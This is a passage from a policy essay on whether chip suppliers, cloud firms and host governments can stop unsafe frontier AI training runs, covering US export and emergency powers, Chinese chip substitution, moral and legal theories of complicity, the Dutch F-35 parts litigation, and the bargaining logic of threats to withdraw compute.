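A developer could also respond to pressure by moving the whole company. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". London's mayor then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to offer help with expanding there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. In June, after the government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, CounterPunch urged AI companies to move their headquarters and operations to any country that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate.

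*Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, by the policy writer Leicht, argues that American allies should want more business from frontier AI companies but cannot attract a whole company. His first reason is that they don't have enough chips. In March 2026 Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at a single American project, while the European Union's entire public stock of AI chips was about 57,000. France's most ambitious private project had not got past a preliminary agreement, and the EU's planned "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028. A company that moved to Europe would therefore wait years for the chips it needed.

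Leicht's second reason is financial. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in New York and hoped to list before OpenAI. If it moved, it would have to reassure investors again and then list on a smaller exchange, while OpenAI went first. Anthropic also believes the next few years will decide who leads in AI, so it is unlikely to accept a long interruption. Leicht adds that a public invitation gives the company no bargaining power, because the White House knows Anthropic can't accept. The company would have to refuse loudly to avoid further retaliation.

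Leicht expects Washington to control foreign firms' remote access to the chips, so that a company could not move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines in more detail how the government would do this. Its argument relies on two sets of powers.

The Export Administration Regulations cover the chips. The president can change the list of controlled items at will, and moving a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. The government could also press foreign chip makers to refuse to sell the company more chips, by threatening the makers' access to American equipment and software.

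The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company moving overseas would almost certainly need such transactions, so the president could use the act to keep its money, equipment and model weights from leaving the country.

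Neither power requires a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison. Redwood points out that a president can therefore keep a company in the country much more easily than nationalise it, since taking private property does require Congress's consent.

Leaving secretly would be close to impossible. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. It could abandon the chips and leave with only what its staff remember, but it would then lose its weights, its American investors and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States. Redwood Research doubts that it could still compete.

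CounterPunch cites a 1990s case about encryption software to argue that code is speech, and that the constitution therefore forbids the government to control AI models, which are code. Even if a court accepted this for weights, the argument wouldn't cover chips or bank transfers. The emergency powers act may be the weaker part of the case for government control, because it requires a threat from abroad and the company causing the trouble would be American. Redwood thinks that frontier AI passing out of American control would qualify, and that a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't apply because tariffs are taxes, not outright prohibitions. A court might disagree, but the case could take months or years, and the export rules would still restrict the chips in the meantime.

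Leicht and Redwood together make a strong enough case to reject one version of this view, in which an American developer escapes its own government's safety rules by moving abroad. Redwood counts rules motivated by catastrophic risk among the reasons a company might want to leave, and concludes that companies can no longer credibly threaten to do so, a threat they have used against regulation before.

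The same facts weaken other countries' ability to halt training, because the United States can stop a developer from leaving but no government can stop an American developer from bringing its work home. If the UAE or Britain attached safety conditions to training on its territory, an American company could decline and build in Texas instead, provided it could get enough electricity, and the American government would probably welcome the move. If the American government wanted an unsafe run to continue, its export powers would help keep the chips, staff and weights out of other governments' reach.

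### Which work a developer can place overseas

Most companies that want to spread their risks will keep their headquarters where they are and put some of their data centres abroad. The host country's leverage depends on what those data centres do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) distinguishes training from inference, the running of a finished model to answer queries. A company serving users in Asia or the Gulf has reason to run inference nearby, because distance slows the answers and uses more bandwidth. Training depends far less on location, so it can go wherever there is enough cheap power and a government willing to allow it.

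The displacement view is more plausible before a site exists, because a developer planning next year's run can compare countries, several of which offer subsidies and quick permits. Local opposition has led some American counties to suspend new data centres, and it can send a training site to another state or to the Gulf, where recent agreements with Washington allow for very large sites.

Once a large training cluster is running, it is expensive and slow to replace. Brookings warns that countries hosting much of America's computing capacity could use it to influence American decisions in a crisis. Hosting abroad also increases the risk of physical attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and no agreement with a host government can rule out another attack.

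Leicht recommends to America's allies roughly what Brookings lists as a risk to the United States. He wants a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business to be in allied democracies, partly because, like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, he thinks hosts could gain influence by threatening to take that compute offline. If a developer broke its promise of access to the latest model, a host could also threaten to shut down the developer's local data centre.

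These threats could win concessions, but they are poorly suited to halting a training run. In the terms of the earlier example, a country that hosts only inference controls some of the developer's slack. Closing its data centres would hurt customers and revenue, but the run would continue in another country. To disrupt the run, the host would first have to attract training, and the security concerns that Brookings describes give Washington good reasons to keep the most important training in the United States. Brookings does not yet say which work can go to which countries under what conditions, but it plans to address that question over the following nine months.

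A country competing to host training also has to appeal to developers. Leicht suggests offering, among other things, lower taxes, quick construction permits, and copyright and data rules at least as permissive as America's. None of this requires a country to give up safety conditions, and he presents hosting as a way to gain influence. But a government that has just relaxed several laws to win a data centre will find it awkward to threaten to close it.

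### How leverage weakens over time

The discussion so far concerns a developer using today's chips and methods. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's proposal for an Off Switch, identifies fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to act together. He also rates how easily governments could reverse each one. The table lists the pathways that most directly affect control of compute.

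| Pathway | Why it weakens control | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread beyond tracking | Developers can train where nobody is looking | Difficult |
| Chip production spreads to more makers | Refusal by one maker matters less | Difficult |
| Distributed training | A run no longer needs one large site | Difficult |
| Algorithmic progress | The same capability needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
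| New paradigms and longer inference | Training compute becomes a poor guide to danger | Almost impossible |
| A catastrophically dangerous model exists | Control has to extend to anyone able to run a copy | Almost impossible |
| Subversion of chip monitoring | Inspectors can't trust what the chips report | Reversible |
| States refuse verification | Rivals can't confirm that others have stopped | Reversible |

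The political pathways are generally easier to reverse than the technical ones. A government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them after a frightening accident, but researchers can't unlearn a better training method.

Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the slack rule. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that needs 40 of a developer's 100 units this year would need about 13 next year and between 4 and 5 the year after. To prevent the training, a supplier would have to withdraw more than 60 units now, about 87 next year and 96 the year after that. These figures assume that the developer's total doesn't change, but it is likely to grow.

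Developers usually spend the savings from more efficient training on a more capable model, so the newest runs stay large and still depend on outside suppliers. This preserves the suppliers' leverage over dangerous training only if the danger always lies in the newest model. If some fixed level of capability is dangerous, more developers can reach it each year with less compute. An outsider that delays such a run for a year may then find that the run fits on chips it doesn't control. In that case, the delay helps only to the extent that governments and researchers made good use of the year.

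Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several sites, weakens the other half of the rule. If a run uses 40 units split evenly across four sites, a landlord who closes one site removes only a quarter of them. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish more efficient methods. Barnett suggests countermeasures such as capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for traffic between sites, though he expects that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. Lowering the size at which monitoring begins would also help, but it would require inspecting many more owners.

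A threat to withhold chips can encourage stockpiling. Barnett expects that some states might stockpile compute if they saw a worldwide prohibition coming, and a developer that anticipates trouble with a supplier has the same incentive. Businesses reasonably ask for advance warning of restrictions, but that warning also gives them time to stockpile.

Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. He recommends keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, fitting new chips with location checks, and steering small buyers towards cloud services so that the hardware stays where governments can find it. These measures would slow the spread of chips but do little about better algorithms. Barnett thinks lasting restraint would also need some limits on research, which are harder to enforce and which most outsiders cannot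 impose.

Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict exactly what a model will be able to do once it is trained. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it is an equally good reason to be cautious about any claim, on either side, that leverage over compute will last a particular number of years.

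### How far Chinese chips replace American ones

American export controls make China the best test of whether a customer can replace a supplier at a chokepoint. Measured by the number of chips shipped, Chinese makers have gone a long way towards replacing Nvidia. Baptista and Pan report figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026 in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 per cent to 678,000 chips, or 34 per cent of the market. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, or 28 per cent, and the next four Chinese makers together had another 19 per cent.

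IDC also divided the market by chip type. Shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for training, fell by 26 per cent to 991,000, about 350,000 fewer than a year earlier. Shipments of other AI chips rose by nearly 80 per cent to 1.016 million, an increase of about 450,000. Judged only by the number of chips, China more than made up for the lost GPUs.

Other estimates differ considerably. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). In December 2025 TrendForce had forecast about 50 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that his company's share had fallen to zero, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's 34 per cent. Smuggling might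 explain part of the gap, but IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones.

Counting chips also exaggerates how much training capacity China has replaced, because the category that grew includes chips meant for running finished models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese makers had passed half of their home market but that Nvidia remained dominant for the most demanding work.

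Manufacturing is part of the reason. Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, is made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has to work without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted. The chip is better at running models than at training them, and Huawei scheduled a version designed for training, the 950DT, for the last quarter of the year.

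The Chinese developer DeepSeek also optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it didn't offer Nvidia or AMD. Huawei had its systems ready to run V4 on the day of release. This shows that a leading Chinese developer can serve its customers on Chinese hardware, but not that it could train its next frontier model on that hardware at the same speed or cost.

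American controls are not the only cause of this. Beijing has promoted domestic chips and requires companies to get approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. But the restrictions gave it an obvious reason to do so, and something similar may be happening with AI models. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that American bans and threats will lead other governments to develop their own AI tools, possibly with Chinese code.

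American developers can't yet easily turn to Chinese chips, because Huawei can't meet demand at home and Washington seems very unlikely to tolerate the switch. Chinese developers are also still short of good training chips. This weakens the view that controls merely move training elsewhere, but only for as long as SMIC's difficulties last. SMIC aims to raise its output of advanced chips fivefold over two years. If it succeeds, and if the 950DT and its successors train well in large clusters, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands will have little left to withhold from a Chinese training run.

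## The view that leverage shifts responsibility without preventing harm

According to a third view, partial leverage mostly gives the outsider a cleaner record without making the public safer. A supplier that cannot stop a training run can still refuse to take part in it. The supplier sells its chips to another customer and its executives can tell a parliamentary inquiry that they acted, but the developer finishes the run on someone else's hardware. Contract conditions can have the same effect. If a cloud company requires a customer to train its models safely but never checks, the clause mainly helps the company defend itself legally.

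Suppose a model trained on rented chips escapes its developer's control and does serious damage. The developer can show that it kept to every contract. The cloud company can reply that it rents out computers and leaves safety to regulators. The regulators may have had power over releasing models but not over training them. The chipmaker had an export licence for each shipment, and the officials who issued the licences were checking for links to China. All of them could be telling the truth, and an inquiry might still find that nobody had been responsible for stopping the training run.

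This complaint is about outsiders' incentives, so it is separate from the concern that training will be displaced. Clearing one's name is usually easier than stopping a developer, so an outsider that mainly wants to do the former will choose a gesture and may then stop looking for anything better. But withdrawing might still be right even if it changes nothing. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly in connection with weapons.

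### Many hands and the excuse that someone else would do it

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands, in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies the idea to large organisations generally, including those behind the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

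Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, because that makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused. Blaming only individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the outcome. He still thinks investigators give up on individuals too early. By the usual criteria, people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

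Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A cloud company that avoids asking what a customer is training could not, therefore, plead ignorance. Thompson is also sceptical of officials who claim that they had no choice, since they usually mean that they disliked the choices available. He writes that American regulators may have had to allow risky deep-water drilling, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, a government that badly wants a data centre could still insist on safety measures.

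The remaining excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", also known as the replaceability argument. It is often true in organisations, where one official can easily replace another, and it is at least as plausible among firms that rent out chips. Thompson objects that the argument proves too much, because if it excuses one supplier it excuses all the others too, and then nobody is responsible for something that all of them did.

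Thompson is mainly concerned with blame, but a supplier also needs to know whether withdrawing would do any good. The philosopher Jonathan Glover took up that question in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that people used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa, and that it would equally excuse a hired killer. Still, he thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

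Glover doesn't think it helps to reply, as people often do, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that an accurate version of the question has to include what other people will do. For a chip supplier, it becomes something like "What if every supplier stayed whenever another would have replaced it?", and the answer is again that nothing changes. A version that ignores other people's behaviour can lead to disastrous choices, such as a country disarming alone.

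Glover makes more progress by separating two kinds of threshold. An election has a sharp one, because a vote affects who wins only if the result is otherwise a tie or one vote short. A power shortage is a matter of degree. One household's heater might lengthen a blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice, but Glover counts it as a share of the total harm. He imagines a hundred bandits who each used to steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Each bandit now takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' plates instead. No villager can detect the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits still take all the lunches.

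AI training includes both kinds of case. Whether the developer has enough compute to finish a run on time is more like the election, with a sharp threshold where its slack runs out. How soon dangerous models arrive, and how many there are, are matters of degree. By Glover's reasoning, a supplier whose chips bring a dangerous model forward by a week has done a week's worth of harm, even if the model would have arrived eventually.

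When an act seems to make no difference at all, Glover looks for side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job may do more useful research, and the refusal may make weapons work less respectable among colleagues. The scientist can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects grow into what Glover calls spirals, in which each departure makes the next more likely, as when holders abandon a currency. He doesn't claim that side effects always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work might have good reason to accept.

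Glover is less sympathetic to people who refuse to take part only to keep their hands clean. He discusses this as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Nobel lecture in which the Russian novelist accepted that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires many people who live by this principle but thinks one can admire someone's character and still disagree with the decision. Those who care too much about their own purity may be letting other people suffer for it. The charge against a supplier that withdraws is similar. A company has even less claim to this scruple, because it is usually protecting its reputation.

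### One supplier among three

Other philosophers deny that responsibility depends on changing the outcome. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for it, however little difference they make. One of his cases is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many airmen that no single one could have saved the city by staying home. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) widens Kutz's principle to blame people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, whether or not they help cause it.

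Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that complicity requires a contribution. Lepora (2017) describes it as a secondary contribution, "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort", to a wrong that someone else commits. Its degree depends on factors such as how close the contribution was to the wrong and how easily the contributor could reverse it. A review of their 2013 book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, also lists how essential and central the contribution was. In judging blame, Lepora and Goodin also consider how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributors were for their own acts, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

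The earlier example, in which a developer has 100 units of compute and the disputed run needs 40, can test these accounts. Suppose the developer owns 10 units and rents 30 from each of three suppliers. One supplier decides the run is unsafe and withdraws. As before, the run finishes on time unless all three withdraw.

If a cause must be something without which the outcome would not have happened, no single supplier caused the run to finish. Thompson uses a looser test for such cases, taken from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to produce the outcome. Each supplier passes this test. The run needs 40 units and the developer has 10 of its own, so one supplier's 30 would have been necessary without the other two suppliers. Lepora and Goodin would presumably call each contribution potentially causal for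 the same reason.

Kutz's principle is harder to apply, because it depends on what the supplier intends. A supplier has joined the project if it designs a cluster for this particular run, sends engineers to maintain it and takes a share of the profits. A supplier that rents out standard chips by the hour has made the run easier but hasn't necessarily joined the project. Lawson's version would also apply to that supplier, once the supplier knew what the chips were for. Lepora and Goodin could place the two suppliers at different points on one scale, which is probably how most people would judge them.

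Once the first supplier leaves, it does better on all these accounts than the two that stay, because it no longer contributes or takes part. But leaving does not undo what it already contributed. If its chips were used for the first half of the training, the developer still has the resulting weights.

A company can therefore have a good moral reason to withdraw that doesn't depend on preventing the harm. This answers part of the objection, since a futile refusal isn't necessarily an evasion of responsibility. The rest of the objection stands, because the training run still finishes on schedule. The company may be right to refuse, but a government is mistaken if it counts that refusal as a safety measure.

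Leaving might do some good if it started one of Glover's spirals. In the example, the first withdrawal slows the run only if both of the other suppliers follow. That is more likely if the first supplier publishes its reasons and the others have employees, insurers or regulators who take those reasons seriously. It is less likely if scarcity lets the remaining suppliers raise their prices. Once two have left, the last supplier determines whether the run slows, because its 30 units take the developer from 10 to 40.

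Staying can sometimes prevent more harm than leaving. A supplier that leaves may no longer see the developer's plans and may lose any contractual right to inspect. Suppose it stays instead, on condition that its engineers can pause training if the model fails a safety test. It would still be complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, but the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* notes that they have a category for contributors who are complicit but not blameworthy. A supplier that stayed to enforce a serious condition might belong there. But a supplier that stays for the money will give the same explanation, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart until the model fails a test.

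### What international law asks of states

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed similar questions about governments in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also be unlawful if the helper had committed it. Under the Commission's commentary, the helper must also have meant to make the act easier, and the help must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential.

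A chip-exporting state therefore couldn't defend itself under Article 16 merely by showing that its customer had another source. But the article would rarely apply to unsafe training. It concerns help to a state, while most frontier developers are private companies whose conduct the law doesn't automatically attribute to their governments. The state that receives the help must also be breaking international law, and no treaty forbids training a dangerous model. Under Article 16, South Korea might be responsible if it deliberately supplied memory chips for another government's unlawful attacks on civilians, but not just because an American company that used Korean memory had skipped its safety tests.

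The International Court of Justice considered a more demanding duty in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia. Parties to the Genocide Convention must prevent genocide as well as refrain from it. The court found that Serbia had neither committed genocide nor been complicit in it at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, because Serbia had strong political, military and financial links with those forces and had not tried to use them.

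The judges described the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to try, which a state can meet even if it fails. Once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, it must use all the means reasonably available to it. The duty demands more of a state with greater capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which depends on its distance from them and the strength of its links with them. Serbia could not have excused itself by proving that its efforts would have been insufficient. The judges called such proof irrelevant, partly because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded where one state's would have failed.

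This reasoning fits partial leverage well. Each of the three suppliers in the example can say that its own withdrawal would have failed, but under the court's approach that is no defence. The court's decision on compensation gives some support to the opposite side. The court could not conclude that the massacre would have been avoided if Serbia had done its duty, so although it declared a breach, it awarded Bosnia no money for it.

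The court limited its reasoning to genocide and did not claim to define every duty to prevent harm. The duty it described binds a chip-exporting state only where that state knows or should know of a serious risk of genocide. Applied by analogy to unsafe training, the standard would require far more of the United States, which has authority over the developer, the chips and most of the data centres, than of a country that hosts one small American data centre. The small host might meet the standard by warning other governments and sharing what it had learned.

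### What is expected of a cloud firm

Companies have a softer standard, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 19, a company's response to a harm depends partly on how it is connected to that harm. If it contributes to the harm, it should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. The commentary defines leverage as the ability to change the practices of whoever is causing the harm.

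A company's connection to the harm may also be weaker, with a customer causing the harm and the company's services directly linked to it. The company should then use whatever leverage it has and try to gain more, for example by working with other companies. If this fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing about the problem and be prepared to accept the consequences.

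A cloud firm that thought a customer was training recklessly could start by asking for test results. It could also write a right to suspend service into the next contract and approach the developer's other hosts. If none of that worked, it would have to consider dropping the customer. Talking to the other hosts could be legally risky, since competition authorities may suspect a cartel when rivals agree to refuse a customer. The principles also protect human rights, and companies have more experience of applying them to forced labour than to catastrophes that haven't happened.

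Under Principle 19, a supplier that was contributing to harm does not fully meet its responsibility by leaving quietly. Leaving ends its own contribution, but the supplier is also responsible for reducing the harm that continues, and it has less leverage to do that after it has left.

### The Dutch F-35 parts

Dutch courts have considered the case of a supplier state that controlled only one supply route. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) described a warehouse at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, one of three in the world that store parts for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. The United States owns the parts until they are installed, but exporting them requires Dutch permission. In 2016 the Dutch government issued a general licence with no end date, which allowed parts to go to Israel without separate approval for each delivery.

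After Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the Dutch trade minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. She cited Israel's security and the damage that stopping the exports would do to relations with Israel, the United States and other countries in the F-35 programme. She also thought nobody had established that Israel was violating international humanitarian law. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum went to court to stop the exports.

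The Dutch government's lawyer, Reimer Veldhuis, made the replaceability argument against a ban on transferring F-35 parts. He told the district court that a ban would be effectively meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts "from another place", according to TRT World's *Dutch court rejects bid to halt transfer of F-35 jet parts*. In December 2023 the judge rejected the organisations' claim, concluding that the government had weighed the relevant interests.

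The Court of Appeal disagreed on 12 February 2024 and gave the government seven days to stop the exports, according to the Library of Congress' *Appeals Court Orders Government to Stop Export of F-35 Fighter Jet Parts* (2024). Under the EU's common position on arms exports, a member state must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. The judges found such a risk. Their evidence included Israel's use of unguided bombs and the destruction of housing and civilian infrastructure, according to the Asser Institute's *Dutch court halts F-35 aircraft deliveries to Israel*. They also read the Geneva Conventions as barring a state from continuing to supply weapons that it knows another state is using for serious violations.

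The clear-risk test covers only what the buyer might do with the goods, so the risk is no less clear if the buyer could get them from someone else.

The minister changed the licence to exclude Israel as a final destination, and the government said it was complying by halting direct exports, VOA reported. But Dutch parts could still reach Israel through the United States. The three organisations returned to court and asked for a fine of €50,000 for each day this continued. The judges did not dispute that exported parts could reach Israel. In July 2024 they ruled that the February order had not addressed routes through other countries, according to Al-Monitor's *Dutch court rejects NGOs' demand for further ban on F-35 exports* (2024). PAX's director, Rolien Sasse, complained that the Netherlands had closed the front door and left the back door "wide open" in PAX's *Appeal against the export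 of Dutch fighter plane parts to Israel*.

The Dutch case illustrates the charge well. The government could truthfully say that it no longer exported F-35 parts directly to Israel, but Israel could still receive them.

The Dutch Supreme Court overturned the February order on 3 October 2025. Its summary of the judgment, *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), explains that judges must show great restraint in foreign policy and security. The court ruled that the appeal judges should have told the minister to apply the clear-risk test instead of applying it themselves. It gave the minister six weeks to apply the test.

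The court's reasoning was less favourable to the government than the result. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, point out that a minister who reassesses a licence and finds a clear risk must suspend or revoke it, whatever other reasons there are to keep it. Neither good relations with Washington nor the existence of another supplier could then save the licence. The court also let the organisations rely on the export rules, because those rules exist partly to protect civilians from the unlawful use of weapons. People at risk from an unsafe training run have no comparable export rule to rely on. Courts elsewhere may be less receptive, even in weapons cases. The High Court in London rejected a challenge to British supplies of F-35 parts in June 2025.

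The government kept the ban. It had continued to argue that Israel could easily find the parts elsewhere and that the Netherlands might lack the power to interfere in an American-run operation, according to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling*. But within hours of the judgment it announced that resuming exports would be unreasonable, and it reached the same conclusion in its formal reassessment. PAX's *Crucial victory* welcomes the ban but claims only that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone "directly" to Israel since February 2024. This is good evidence that a court can make a reluctant supplier state stop, but not that Israel had fewer parts as a result.

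The Supreme Court held that a minister may reassess an existing licence when circumstances change but doesn't have to, which should worry anyone who hopes to write similar rules for chips. The procurator general, who advises the court, had concluded that the treaties do require reassessment. Under the court's interpretation, a minister can avoid finding a clear risk by never reassessing the licence. Thompson would call that deliberate ignorance. A licence that expires avoids part of the problem because officials have to make a new decision, as they will when the American exemption for G42's chips runs out in April 2027.

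### Which rules bind and which are analogies

Few of these rules would apply directly to a supplier of AI chips or computing time.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Force in a case of unsafe training |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and contracts | Their holders and signatories | Binding, but only on the subjects they cover |
| Article 16 on State Responsibility | All states, as customary law | Binding if the state receiving help is itself breaking international law |
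| Duty to prevent genocide | Parties to the Genocide Convention | Binding if there is a serious risk of genocide; otherwise an analogy |
| EU common position and Arms Trade Treaty | EU members and parties to the treaty | Binding for arms; mostly an analogy for ordinary AI chips |
| UN Guiding Principle 19 | Nobody directly | A voluntary standard that a law or contract can make binding |

AI chips and the machines that make them are usually dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. EU governments must consider the common position's concerns when they license such goods, but this is weaker than the duty to refuse that decided the Dutch case. The EU's AI Act is binding law about AI itself, but for the most capable models it puts the main duties on the developer, not on the firm that hosts it.

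Chip-exporting states and cloud firms currently have no general legal duty to prevent unsafe training. The analogies are still useful to anyone drafting such a duty, because lawyers have already considered the excuse that another supplier would step in, and have rejected it in the most serious cases.

### Signs that a measure prevents harm

An outsider's motives are hard to establish, and a company that wants to protect its reputation may prevent harm anyway. Looking at how the measure works is more useful than looking at motives.

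Somebody has to check whether the developer meets the condition. Thompson recommends naming overseers in advance, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. The overseers should know the work well and be independent of the people they oversee. These requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation often depend on it. A cloud company's sales staff would not be independent of its largest customer, while an outside auditor might see only the documents the developer chose to provide.

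Naming the people responsible also makes it easier to repair a system after it fails. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding judgements about individuals. The commission complained that agencies had not shared information but didn't identify who should have shared it, so reformers had little idea which jobs to change. A contract or licence for AI chips could avoid this problem by naming the person who decides whether a model has passed its safety test and the person who can suspend the training run if it hasn't.

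Breaching a condition also needs to have a consequence. The organisations in the Dutch case asked for a daily fine but couldn't get one because the order didn't clearly cover the indirect route. A condition on a training run could fail in the same way if it applied to only one data centre and the developer moved the work to another. The consequence should also affect the current run, which losing next year's chips would not do.

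Finally, the dangerous activity has to fall overall. In the Dutch case, the measure would be how many parts reach Israel by any route, though the government could most easily count those that left Woensdrecht. For AI, the total includes training at the developer's other sites, its next runs and its rivals' runs. A restriction on who may use a finished model, such as the American order against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, doesn't reduce that total unless it also discourages training.

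Nobody can measure all unsafe training, partly because people disagree about what is unsafe and some chips are hidden. A supplier that withdraws can still provide useful evidence by disclosing whether its chips are now idle and, if not, who is using them and on what conditions.

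## When a threat to withhold support works

An outsider can sometimes change a developer's plans just by threatening to withdraw its support. If the developer drops the disputed training run in response, the outsider keeps its customer and its income. The threat can work only if the developer believes it and stands to lose more from the withdrawal than the run is worth.

### The developer's calculation

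Suppose a developer expects to gain B from a disputed run and to lose L if a supplier withdraws. It puts the probability that the supplier will carry out the threat at p. If it goes ahead, it can expect B − pL. If it gives way, it gains and loses nothing. It therefore gives way when

pL > B, which is the same as p > B / L

Suppose a training run is worth $3 billion to the developer (B) and losing the supplier's support would cost it $6 billion (L). The developer will stop the run only if it thinks the supplier is more likely than not to withdraw support. At a probability of 40 per cent, the expected loss is $2.4 billion, which is less than the run is worth. At 60 per cent, the expected loss is $3.6 billion, so the developer does better to stop.

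The threat can fail if the developer can replace the supplier's chips quickly. Suppose the $6 billion consists of $500 million in lost revenue a month for the year it would take to find other chips. If the developer could find them in nine months, L would fall to $4.5 billion and p would have to exceed two thirds. At six months, L would equal B, and the developer would have no reason to give way even if it were certain the supplier would act. A supplier with a large share of a developer's compute can therefore have less leverage than one with a small share that takes longer to replace.

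This version of the rule assumes that the developer can still finish the run and collect B after the supplier leaves. If the withdrawal would also stop the run, the developer risks losing B as well, and the threat works when p exceeds B / (B + L), which is one third in the example.

The supplier can also offer something in return, such as cheaper chips for a developer that accepts a safety test. A reward of $1 billion for giving way would lower the required probability from one half to one third. The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that whoever makes a threat loses something only if it fails, while whoever makes a promise loses something only if it succeeds. He thinks threats work better for deterring someone from starting something, and promises for getting someone to stop.

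Stopping someone also requires a deadline, because otherwise the target can delay until it has what it wants. A developer in the middle of a training run need only keep negotiating until the model is finished. A threat made before the run begins avoids this problem but is vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics. The developer could extend a permitted experiment a little at a time, with no single step large enough to justify withdrawing support, until it had completed the forbidden run.

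B, the value the developer places on the training run, is the hardest number to establish because it depends on the developer's beliefs about the future. A company that expects to fail without its next model may value the run at far more than $3 billion, and then no single supplier could threaten a loss large enough to stop it.

### Why the supplier might not go through with it

The developer's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the supplier would do after a refusal. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), originally a 1959 lecture, describes a game in which the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Threats tend to be implausible because punishing usually hurts the threatener too.

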